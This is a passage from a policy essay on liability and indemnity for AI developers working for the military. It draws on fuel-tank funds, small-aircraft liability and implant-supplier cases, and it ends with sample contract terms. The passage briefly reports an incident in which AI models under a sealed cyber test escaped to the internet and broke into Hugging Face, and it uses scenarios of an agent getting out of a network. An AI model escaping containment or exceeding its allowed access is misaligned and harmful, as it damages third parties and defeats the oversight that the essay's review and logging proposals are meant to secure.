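In *Boyle*, the Court also argued that some contractors would decline to build what the government wanted. In the example, a developer that expected to earn $22 million a year would turn down a contract that cost it $25 million in safeguards and damages, but would accept it if a conditional indemnity reduced that cost to $20 million. The military could also keep the developer by paying $3 million more, so a refusal of this kind is mostly a disagreement about price.

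A company may not decide on average cost alone if its survival is at risk. The invented developer has nearly a 10 percent chance of losing everything within ten years with basic safeguards, and about a 4 percent chance with strong ones. Leaders who give that risk more weight than it has in the averages would probably spend the extra $3 million a year on strong safeguards or refuse the contract. The developer's preference for basic safeguards could therefore easily change, and real companies may well be more careful than the table suggests. An indemnity removes this extra caution because it removes the threat of ruin.

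*Post-Katrina Reconstruction Liability* (Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer, 2006) sets a sensible test for claims that contractors need protection. It examines a Senate bill that would have extended the government contractor defense to companies clearing up after Hurricane Katrina, and argues that such immunity was undesirable without evidence that qualified companies were refusing the work or that the insurance market had failed. Two executives' statements to the Senate weakened the contractors' case on the first point. One said his company had gone to work on an oral agreement, and the other said his had started "on little more than a handshake".

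Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer also gave examples of choices that immunity would affect. A debris company can hire drivers with clean safety records or cheaper drivers, and it can send hazardous waste around a neighborhood or through it. If nobody can sue, residents bear the risk of the cheaper choice, although they have no say in it. Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer preferred indemnity or a compensation fund for risks that companies truly can't insure. Immunity attracts lawmakers who worry about the deficit, since its cost never appears in the budget.

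Eight companies are willing to put AI on classified networks, but any of them may already have an indemnity, so their willingness doesn't show whether developers need one.

### Developers that can pay

Many of the companies supplying frontier models are far richer than the hypothetical developer. Ramakrishnan notes that the leading AI companies and their cloud partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on next-generation systems. A company that could pay the full $10 billion, and expected to lose every suit, would choose strong safeguards without indemnity.

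If victims won only one suit in five, though, the rich company would expect to pay $2 billion after an accident. It would face the same costs as the smaller developer under full liability, so it would choose basic safeguards. A wealthy developer may also limit what it can lose by signing contracts through a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests extending liability to the parent, which works if the parent has money at stake and controls what the subsidiary does. In many AI cases, the parent trained the model, so a victim might be able to sue the parent for its own carelessness.

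No company could pay for every accident it might cause. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman proposes that when an AI company can't pay for a catastrophe, the rest of the industry should cover the remainder, with riskier companies paying more. Under this rule, rivals in the invented example would owe the $8 billion that the developer couldn't pay. The developer's move from basic to strong safeguards would cost it $3 million and save its rivals an expected $48 million a year, so they would have good reason to press for the move or even pay for it.

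Military secrecy would make that pressure hard to apply, because rivals can't inspect safeguards on a classified network. A government that grants an indemnity has the same financial interest as those rivals, and it can get access. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme, like indemnity, has little effect if courts rarely find companies liable.

For the richest developers, a conditional indemnity has only a narrow use. In the example, it would lead a company able to pay $10 billion to adopt strong safeguards only if victims won between 15 and 25 percent of suits. Below that range, the company would turn the indemnity down. Above it, the company would choose strong safeguards anyway, so the government would take over up to $40 million a year in expected damages that the company could afford to pay, without any gain in safety.

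## Evidence from industries where liability changed

The invented developer always picked the cheapest option, though real companies may not. The best evidence would come from defense contractors, but no published study appears to have measured whether their products became more or less safe after *Boyle*, or whether contractors with an indemnity take less care than those without one. The justices in *Boyle* disagreed about how liability affects prices and safety, and nearly four decades later no measurements show who was right.

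Such a study would be hard to do. *Boyle* changed the law for the whole country at once, after some appeals courts had already begun protecting contractors, so there is no clean comparison group. Military accidents also have many causes besides design, including maintenance, weather and enemy fire.

Indemnities are even harder to study. Officials grant them for the most dangerous work, so a high accident rate among indemnified contractors wouldn't prove that the indemnity had made them careless. The Pentagon also keeps no central register of indemnities. Contractors at the nuclear weapons sites broke the law under a complete indemnity, but there are no similar sites without one for comparison.

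*Hencely* may let researchers study how liability affects contractors' safety practices, because it removed a broad protection that only some federal circuits had offered. But the same companies work for the military across circuits, which makes the circuits harder to compare, and the military would have to release its accident records.

In other industries, lawmakers changed who paid for accidents in one state or for one group of products, so economists could compare the results with places or products where liability had not changed.

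### Michigan's fuel tanks

In 1988 federal rules began to require gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund that paid for cleanups and harm to third parties. Owners in such programs typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fiberglass or old bare steel, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost.

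By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. In 2004 one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A past leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent.

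Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, excluding 1995, the year of the change.

| Leaks per 100 facilities per year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (closed its fund) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
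| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal technical standards were tightening, but they fell most in Michigan. Compared with Illinois, Michigan avoided about 3,200 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. On a more cautious comparison, if Michigan had only matched Illinois's percentage drop, it would still have had about 2,000 more leaks than it did.

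About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, which cut back on old tanks more than stations in the other states did. The rest came from closures, because the stations that closed in Michigan had been leakier than those that closed in Illinois, though the two states lost nearly the same share of their stations. This explanation is less certain than the overall difference between the two states, because installation dates were missing for more than half of the Illinois tanks. Yin and colleagues hoped that others would repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their funds.

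The Pentagon's indemnity resembles the old Michigan fund because developers pay no premium for it, whatever their safety record. If they respond to financial incentives as fuel tank owners did, the indemnity will lead to more accidents.

Attaching conditions to free cover may not be enough. The state funds required owners to meet federal technical standards, but officials often failed to enforce this. One federal official told the researchers that getting leaks cleaned up mattered more than punishing owners who broke the rules. Refusing to pay would have left the pollution in the ground. The Pentagon would face the same dilemma if it learned after an accident that an indemnified developer had skipped its tests, because withholding the money could leave the victims unpaid. It would do better to check the tests before any accident happens.

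In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) concluded that insurance for fuel tanks can work where fines and safety rules fail because small companies escape fines through bankruptcy and companies ignore the rules.

However, private insurers could price tank leaks because there were so many of them. Michigan alone had well over 1,000 a year, and engineers knew that old steel corrodes. Serious accidents with military AI are too rare for insurers to price them this way. Suppose the military ran ten of the invented cyber agents for ten years. With basic safeguards and a 1 percent yearly risk of an accident for each agent, the chance of no accident would be 37 percent. With strong safeguards and a 0.4 percent risk, it would be 67 percent. An insurer could therefore learn little from a clean record about which safeguards the developer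 had used, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

Insurers could instead charge less for visible features such as a separate shutdown control, much as they do for double walls. But they would need to know how much each feature reduces the risk, and AI has no equivalent of the engineering research on corrosion. The training case is more promising, because an insurer could count near misses across hundreds of vehicles.

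The other difference is that someone nearly always had to pay for a leaking tank. Owners had to report a leak within a day or risk fines of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked the site whenever an owner removed a tank. Insurers set premiums according to the claims they expect rather than the harm done, so premiums encourage safety only if victims can collect. In the strike case, the relatives would rarely learn of the software's role and would rarely win in court, so the developer's premium could stay low however many civilians its errors helped to kill.

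### Old aircraft and their pilots

Small aircraft can fly for decades, and by the 1980s American manufacturers were facing lawsuits over planes they had built many years earlier. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for small planes that were at least 18 years old. About 65 percent of the fleet was already that old.

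Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study how liability affects the people who use a product. When the law shifts losses from makers to users, both usually change their behavior. But the manufacturers had designed and sold these planes long before, so a change in accidents most likely came from owners and pilots. Accidents became about 13.6 percent less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable, according to Tabarrok's 2013 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

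Helland and Tabarrok set out the method in detail in an earlier working paper, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008). They followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and estimated a drop of about 11 percent. Planes that turned 18 after the law passed showed nearly the same drop. When they pretended that the law had taken effect in 1987, they found no drop. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a reduction of about 15 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

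Owners retired old planes sooner and flew them much less at night. Pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and their planes were more likely to have had a recent inspection. The evidence on these precautions is indirect because it comes from records of planes that had accidents. To reduce this problem, the economists looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed only on the weather, reasoning that these happen to careful and careless pilots alike. It is also unclear which types of accident declined. The working paper found a drop only in minor accidents, and the economists did not trust the figure because it was so large. Tabarrok's later summary also reports a drop in major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

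The study supports the argument that the military should bear the loss when it controls how a system is used. But shielding the manufacturer worked because pilots who crashed old planes after 1994 could no longer expect compensation from it, which gave them a reason to fly carefully. A commander loses nothing when the relatives of people killed in a strike lose their claim against the developer. Shielding the developer from those claims would weaken its reasons to be careful without giving the military any new ones.

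The training case has a similar problem because the Army pays the same benefits whether or not the family can sue the vehicle maker, and soldiers can't refuse to exercise beside a vehicle they distrust. An indemnity paid from the budget of the office that chose the vehicle would resemble the 1994 law more than immunity would, because the user would bear the loss.

The law also left manufacturers liable for a plane's first 18 years, and the period restarted for each newly installed part. The study therefore can't show how manufacturers would have designed new planes if they had been protected from the start. AI developers keep making design decisions after a sale, each time they update a model. If the 18-year period restarted with every update, the military would probably retire a model before its developer was protected.

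Helland and Tabarrok add that aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information, so users of other products might not respond the same way. They also note that pilots' associations lobbied hard for the law because they preferred having planes to buy over being able to sue, which is good evidence that the bargain suited pilots. The foreign civilians who would lose their claims against AI developers have no comparable say in Congress.

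Liability can also make people less safe by keeping old products in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that small-plane manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. They also estimated that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent. A developer could similarly argue that lawsuits would leave the military with older and less accurate targeting tools, but this holds only if the new tools are safer, and the records of strikes in Somalia do not support that claim.

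### Suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients and their spouses then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which could still pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars.

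In January 1993 DuPont told its customers that it would phase out sales to makers of permanent implants. Other large suppliers left the market too. In one survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that stayed wanted an indemnity from the buyer and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and other assets to honor it.

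Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used 46,645 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 to measure the effect on new products. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started. After 1990, patents for other implants fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices. Companies' applications to sell the highest-risk kinds of implant fell too. Implant patents fell much less among foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States, than among American ones. This suggests that much of the drop came from the loss of suppliers, not just from patients losing confidence in implants.

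In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from lawsuits over the implants if their material was not defective and they had no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis only illustrative, because implant makers had also been finding substitute materials and giving suppliers stronger indemnities.

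A large AI developer could end up in DuPont's position if military sales are a small part of its business. Much like Vitek's bankruptcy, the government's immunity would lead injured people to seek compensation from whichever company can still pay. Galasso and Luo expect the problem to arise in AI and robotics, where small companies often build on a large supplier's product.

DuPont left the implant business without losing a trial. An AI developer in the same position might stay if the government paid its legal costs or if courts could dismiss weak claims early. Neither measure would require the government to pay damages for the developer's carelessness.

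The comparison fits best when the developer has little to do with the weapon. An OpenAI model that only turns a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions is a little like DuPont's polymer. A developer that trains a model to recognize targets is more like Vitek, and under a rule like the 1998 one it would probably count as a designer and get no protection.

The Pentagon may also find it easier to replace a supplier than implant makers did. Some implant makers had nowhere else to buy their materials, whereas Palantir said it had replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact. A court ruling that frightened every developer at once would be a greater danger than the loss of one supplier. The jaw implant lawsuits frightened even suppliers that had never sold to Vitek.

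Patents also measure how much companies invent, not how safe the results are, and some of the implants that were never developed might have injured people. A later study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over medical devices seemed to push companies toward safer designs. Two earlier large studies found that higher liability was associated with more research spending and more patents on average. The implant case therefore seems to be an exception. It depended on a rich supplier with little to gain from the market, and on customers that might go bankrupt and leave the supplier with the claims.

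A drone start-up that sells only to the military has no larger business to protect, and a big accident would bankrupt it whether or not it had been careful. Michigan's small gas stations are probably a better guide to its behavior than DuPont is.

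## Drafting an indemnity that keeps safeguards in place

Officials often failed to enforce the safety conditions of state fuel-tank funds. The same could happen with an indemnity for military AI unless its terms specify, before any accident, what the company must do to be covered, who checks that it complies, and what happens if it doesn't. Officials can negotiate some of these terms, as the Navy did when it toughened the standard clause for its submarine missile work. Others, such as fines, would need an act of Congress.

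### Which harms the clause covers

A drafter can define the covered risk by the software fault or by the operation and the injury. Naming the fault keeps the government from paying for unrelated accidents, but someone then has to establish what the software did. After the 2024 strike in Iraq, the military could not tell whether AI had played any part. A definition such as "death, injury or damage from strikes planned with the software" avoids most of that dispute. It also covers mistakes the company could easily have prevented, so the indemnity has to rely more on its safety conditions to make the company prevent them.

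Vague wording can lead to long, expensive disputes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes a dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the parties did not settle until January 2024. An indemnity should therefore name an official from outside the office that bought the system and set a deadline for that official to decide whether an accident qualifies.

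Wording can also be too broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. An indemnity with the same words would apply whenever a plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

### Who qualifies

The Energy Department's nuclear indemnity covers anyone liable for an accident, while the standard military clause covers a subcontractor only with an official's written approval. Broad cover spares victims from working out which company can pay. It also protects companies that promised nothing about safety, such as a supplier that labeled training images carelessly. Case-by-case approval avoids this, but a developer that replaces another mid-contract may have no cover for months.

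A compromise is for the indemnity to list the roles that qualify and cover each company once it passes its own safety review. The clause should bind the parent company that trained the model as well as the subsidiary that signed the contract. Otherwise, the safety duties may fall only on a company with few assets.

Under the standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the prime contractor indemnifies the subcontractor and the government reimburses the prime contractor. A direct promise from the government would better protect a developer working as a subcontractor if the prime contractor went bankrupt.

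### The company's share

Requiring the contractor to pay losses up to a fixed amount, as in the Navy's deal with a submarine contractor, is simple. Requiring it to pay a percentage of the loss gives it more reason to keep an accident small, though without a cap that share could bankrupt a start-up.

A drafter can combine a deductible, a percentage share and a cap. Suppose the company pays the first $10 million and 10 percent of everything above its insurance, up to half its net assets. The hypothetical developer worth $2 billion would then pay about $1 billion after a $10 billion accident, and a shutdown control that halved the damage would save it about $500 million. If victims could reliably collect, that would make careful work worthwhile even where no inspector could see it, without leading the developer to refuse the indemnity.

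### Whether anyone will insure the rest

Insurance would put an insurer, rather than the government, in charge of checking the company, but little coverage is available. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and even OpenAI reportedly had only about $300 million of cover. Large developers can insure themselves through a captive, an insurer they own, but the captive pays claims with the developer's own money.

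Besides lacking accident records, insurers are wary because three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of customers at once (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, roughly what the hypothetical developer would spend on strong safeguards.

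Investors might take some of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high return but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. It estimates that five large developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, with safer companies paying less. That pricing depends on public disclosure and outside audits, which aren't possible for a classified targeting system.

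The clause should require the contractor to buy whatever insurance is available for the particular operation, and coverage from a captive, an insurer the contractor itself owns, should not count. The insurer should also confirm in writing that its policy covers AI. Trout and colleagues use the term "silent coverage" for a policy that neither expressly includes nor excludes the risk. Because the indemnity pays only what insurance does not, such a policy could leave the government and the insurer each waiting for the other to pay while victims went unpaid. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, began requiring this kind of clarity for cyber risks in 2019.

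Higher insurance premiums will not give every company a reason to be careful. Under a contract that reimburses costs, the military repays the premiums for insurance it has required or approved, so taxpayers cover the higher premium a careless company is charged. Under a fixed-price contract, the company would bear that cost.

Where no insurer will sell cover, the government could charge contractors a fee for indemnifying them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the old nuclear indemnity fee depended only on a reactor's power output, so it gave operators no reason to take more care once they had built the plant. A fee based on a military contract's value would have the same flaw. Trout would instead base fees on a regular survey of experts, including the developers, with payments designed to reward honest answers. For secret systems there may be too few informed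 outsiders to survey, so a fee that falls when the system does well in government tests is more practical.

### Checking safeguards before cover begins

The SAFETY Act is a precedent for protecting a company only after a review, but that review relies mostly on the company's documents. The military could test the system itself, which would solve the problem of access to classified networks. But the Pentagon's office for responsible AI has been short-staffed, and officials rushing a program may treat approval as a formality.

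The alternative is a licensed private reviewer. Connecticut enacted a pilot in June 2026 that will license up to five such bodies from July 2027. The state sets the safety outcomes, and the reviewers write the technical criteria and check AI systems against them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own reviewers, much as banks shopped among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS, whose research was sponsored by the non-profit behind the idea, replies that licensing and bans on conflicts of interest distinguish these reviewers from the rating agencies. These rules help, but a reviewer that hopes for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. It would be better if the government assigned the reviewer and the company paid.

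The reviewer also has to try to break the safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber test in a sealed environment found a previously unknown flaw in the software containing them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident resembled the network case, but no hospital was involved. A reviewer using a checklist to confirm that the environment was sealed would probably have approved it.

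A model that keeps changing needs more than one review. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have large developers undergo a review every six months and allow extra audits after a major model change. A contract has to define "major", for instance as any update that lowers the score on an agreed test by more than a set amount. Reviewing every update could delay a repair that soldiers needed, even though it would be safer in theory.

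### Tests, logs and bad news

An indemnity that excludes known flaws gives a company an incentive not to look for them, but covering all known flaws gives it an incentive not to repair them. The clause can avoid both problems by listing the tests the company must run and continuing to cover any flaw it reports promptly. When the company reports a flaw, the military must choose in writing whether to wait for a repair, restrict the system's use or accept the risk.

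Aviation provides the model for reporting near misses. NASA runs a system that removes names from the reports and gives people who file them some protection from enforcement. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year. But complete confidentiality would be wrong for an accident that injures someone, because the report may be the victim's only evidence.

Logs should record the model version, its output and what the operator saw, and the military should keep a copy that the company can't alter. After the break-in, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions. No contract with OpenAI entitled it to one, and CSIS reported that OpenAI had not agreed.

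### When the company misbehaves

If a company's leaders commit misconduct, the standard military indemnity clause still protects victims by paying their claims, while the Navy's version deters the company by withdrawing all cover. The government could do both by paying the victims and then recovering the money from the company. Congress rejected that idea for nuclear contractors, who objected that courts could not reliably distinguish degrees of negligence.

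A narrow trigger for repayment would answer much of that objection. The company would repay the government only if someone who signs off on safety work had falsified a result or hidden a known failure. Similarly, an Ohio bill on AI reviews would remove a company's legal protection if it concealed a material risk discovered after the review. A junior employee's lie would not trigger repayment by itself, though it might if a manager had ignored signs of it.

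A company that skips an agreed test should pay a larger share of any losses, even if it deceived no one. This penalty is more credible than cancelling the whole indemnity, which is so severe that officials might never do it.

### When the military orders a safeguard removed

A developer that obeys an order to remove a safeguard has a strong claim to full cover for the harm that follows, but only if officials really gave the order and understood it.

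The Eleventh Circuit's rule of full warning and clear authorization is a good starting point. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Boyle*, but the parties can still agree to it in a contract. The developer would explain in writing what the safeguard prevents and show test results with and without it before a named senior official signs. The government's payments should come first from the budget of the office that gave the order.

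The two sides may still disagree about whether the safeguard would have prevented the accident. The military gave the order and holds the records, so it should have to prove that the safeguard would not have prevented it.

### Inspections and penalties

The Energy Department can fine its nuclear contractors before anyone is hurt, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Pentagon would need Congress to grant it similar authority, but it can already write contracts that let it withhold part of each payment until the company passes inspection. Withholding payment is easier to enforce than a fine, but it tempts program managers to release the money early to keep a project on schedule, so the inspectors should report to someone else.

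Secrecy weakens every check, but the indemnity rarely needs to be secret. Brookhaven National Laboratory publishes the indemnity clause from its federal contract, and the clause is copied from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Pentagon could announce each AI indemnity and publish the general risk it covers and the reviewer's name without revealing how the system works.

### Getting the money to victims

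A military indemnity clause could copy the waiver of defenses in Price-Anderson, because a successful contractor defense would leave victims with nothing. The company would give up the government contractor and combat defenses for covered claims, and the government would agree not to insist on them. Companies would accept this more readily than a waiver without indemnity, since the government would pay most of the cost. Officials may resist the clause because it would raise the government's costs.

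Judges can still dismiss a case as a political question whatever the parties agree, and the government may still need to protect secrets. A panel with security clearances could instead examine the logs and recommend settlements. The standard indemnity covers reasonable settlements of claims against the company, so officials could probably approve the panel's recommendations where liability was in dispute. Paying people who had no plausible legal claim would need new legislation.

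A fund could also pay victims without any finding of fault. Trout warns that national compensation funds do the most to encourage carelessness, citing the American oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. The company should therefore owe its usual share of whatever the fund pays.

### When the cover ends

Companies want permanent protection because claims can arrive decades later, and the standard clause provides it by remaining in force after the contract ends. But an indemnity without an end date lets officials forget why they granted it. The clause can address both concerns by covering harm from use during a two-year term, whenever the claim arrives, and requiring a fresh decision to cover later use. Trout recommends similar expiry dates, or a gradual transfer of risk back to companies. Renewal could become automatic in practice, so the approving official should have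 to explain how insurance, test results and the accident record have changed since the last decision.

### Rival proposals

Several proposals would replace individually negotiated indemnities with a general system. CSIS would begin with a national database of AI incidents and add a federal backstop only later. Companies and their insurers would pay the first layer of losses, the industry would pay the second, and the government would cover losses above both. Trout and colleagues suggest about $500 million for the first layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. They also cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance program, which works as a subsidy, made companies less careful. Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) likewise proposes a system based on Price-Anderson, with a pricing model and public oversight.

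Waiting for data is sensible, because a government can't price an indemnity without understanding the risk. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated and expect a private market to develop. CSIS answers that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out, so it will cost nothing. But a backstop can make companies less careful before anyone claims on it. A backstop for civilian losses may also exclude war, in which case it wouldn't cover the strike case.

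Trout would instead require the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes. If insurers refused, the developers could form a mutual insurer, as nuclear utilities did, or the government could force insurers to pool the risk. Trout would also make developers exclusively liable, but they need not end up paying for the military's choices. Trout and colleagues explain that a company with exclusive liability can usually still seek reimbursement from others, so the government could agree to indemnify it. Inspection would be difficult, because the military would be very unlikely to let a mutual insurer owned by a developer's rivals examine its classified systems.

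The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make advanced AI developers strictly liable, without a cap, when a model causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would also void any contract term that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a developer for this liability. According to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the aim is to protect smaller companies from developers that push liability onto them.

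The bill's ban probably does not cover the United States, although the bill does not define "person". Courts normally presume that the word excludes the government, and a state can't cancel an indemnity that federal law authorizes. The ban also binds only that state's courts, while a developer would enforce a Pentagon indemnity in a federal court or before a contract appeals board. The bill poses more of a problem when the developer is a subcontractor, because under the standard clause the prime contractor, which is a person, indemnifies the developer. The developer could argue that federal approval protects that promise, but a direct promise from the government would avoid the question.

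Others would give developers no protection at all. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposes a federal moratorium on state AI rules, warning that it would leave a regulatory vacuum. Weil was answering Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who thinks differing state liability rules would slow innovation and burden small developers. For military AI, the case against protection is strong when a developer can pay for its own accidents and rivals are willing to do the work, because taxpayers would otherwise cover the losses of a company whose shareholders keep the profits. The case is weaker when the military has overruled the developer. Refusing indemnities would still leave developers with the contractor defenses, so removing all protection would also require Congress to narrow those defenses.

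### A sample set of terms

These terms combine the choices above. The amounts are illustrative.

1. **Risk.** The government covers death, injury, property damage and interruption of computer services, including lost revenue, from the named operation. Nobody has to show how the model failed.
2. **Companies.** The developer, its parent and the prime contractor each receive a direct promise once they pass a safety review.
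3. **Shares.** The liable company pays the first $10 million. Its insurer pays the next layer, in an amount set for each operation. The government pays 90 percent of the rest and the company 10 percent, up to half the company's net assets.
4. **Review.** A reviewer chosen by the government and paid by the company tests the safeguards before use, every six months and after major model changes.
5. **Reports.** The company keeps logs, reports accidents within 72 hours and reports newly found flaws within seven days. A prompt report never reduces its cover.
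6. **Lapses.** A company that skips an agreed test pays 50 percent of the top layer instead of 10 percent, unless it proves that the test would have made no difference.
7. **Deceit.** If someone who signs off on safety work hides a flaw or falsifies a result, the government pays the victims and recovers everything from the company.
8. **Orders.** The company pays nothing for harm caused by removing a safeguard on a senior official's informed, written order.
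9. **Victims.** The company does not use the government contractor or combat defenses. The government pays victims directly, and a cleared panel can recommend early payments.
10. **Term.** Cover lasts two years and includes later claims over harm during that time. The government publishes its existence and general scope.

### Three losses of $100 million

Suppose each test case causes $100 million of harm, the developer is worth $2 billion, and a court or settlement makes it liable for the full $100 million. Suppose also that insurers will sell up to $50 million of cover for the vehicle and up to $25 million for the cyber agent, but none for the strike. The table is in millions of dollars.

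| Case and conduct | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, developer met its duties | 19 | 0 | 81 |
| Strike, caused by a safeguard's removal on a valid order | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Training, developer met its duties | 14 | 50 | 36 |
| Training, developer skipped an agreed test | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Network, developer met its duties | 16.5 | 25 | 58.5 |
| Network, developer's safety chief hid an earlier escape | 100 | 0 | 0 |

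In the strike case, the promise not to use the contractor defenses matters more to the relatives than the shares do, because without it their suit would probably fail and the indemnity would pay nothing. Even with the promise, they would have to prove that the developer was careless or persuade the panel to recommend a settlement. The award for a few deaths would probably be far below $100 million. If it were $5 million, the developer would pay all of it, and the office that ordered the strike would pay nothing.

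The clause can't close one gap in the training case. If the state reduces the award by the Army's share of the fault, and a jury puts that share at 40 percent, the family receives $60 million. The developer pays $10 million and its insurer $50 million. The government pays nothing, even though the Army was partly at fault, because *Feres* still protects it, and Congress would have to change that.

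In the network case, the hospital might also have a claim against the government if a technician had left a connection open in breach of a binding rule. If a court divided the fault equally and each side paid its half, the government would owe $50 million directly. Of the other $50 million, the developer would pay $11.5 million, its insurer $25 million and the government $13.5 million under the indemnity. The developer would save only $5 million compared with taking all the blame, so it would have little reason to spend years arguing over whose mistake let the agent out.
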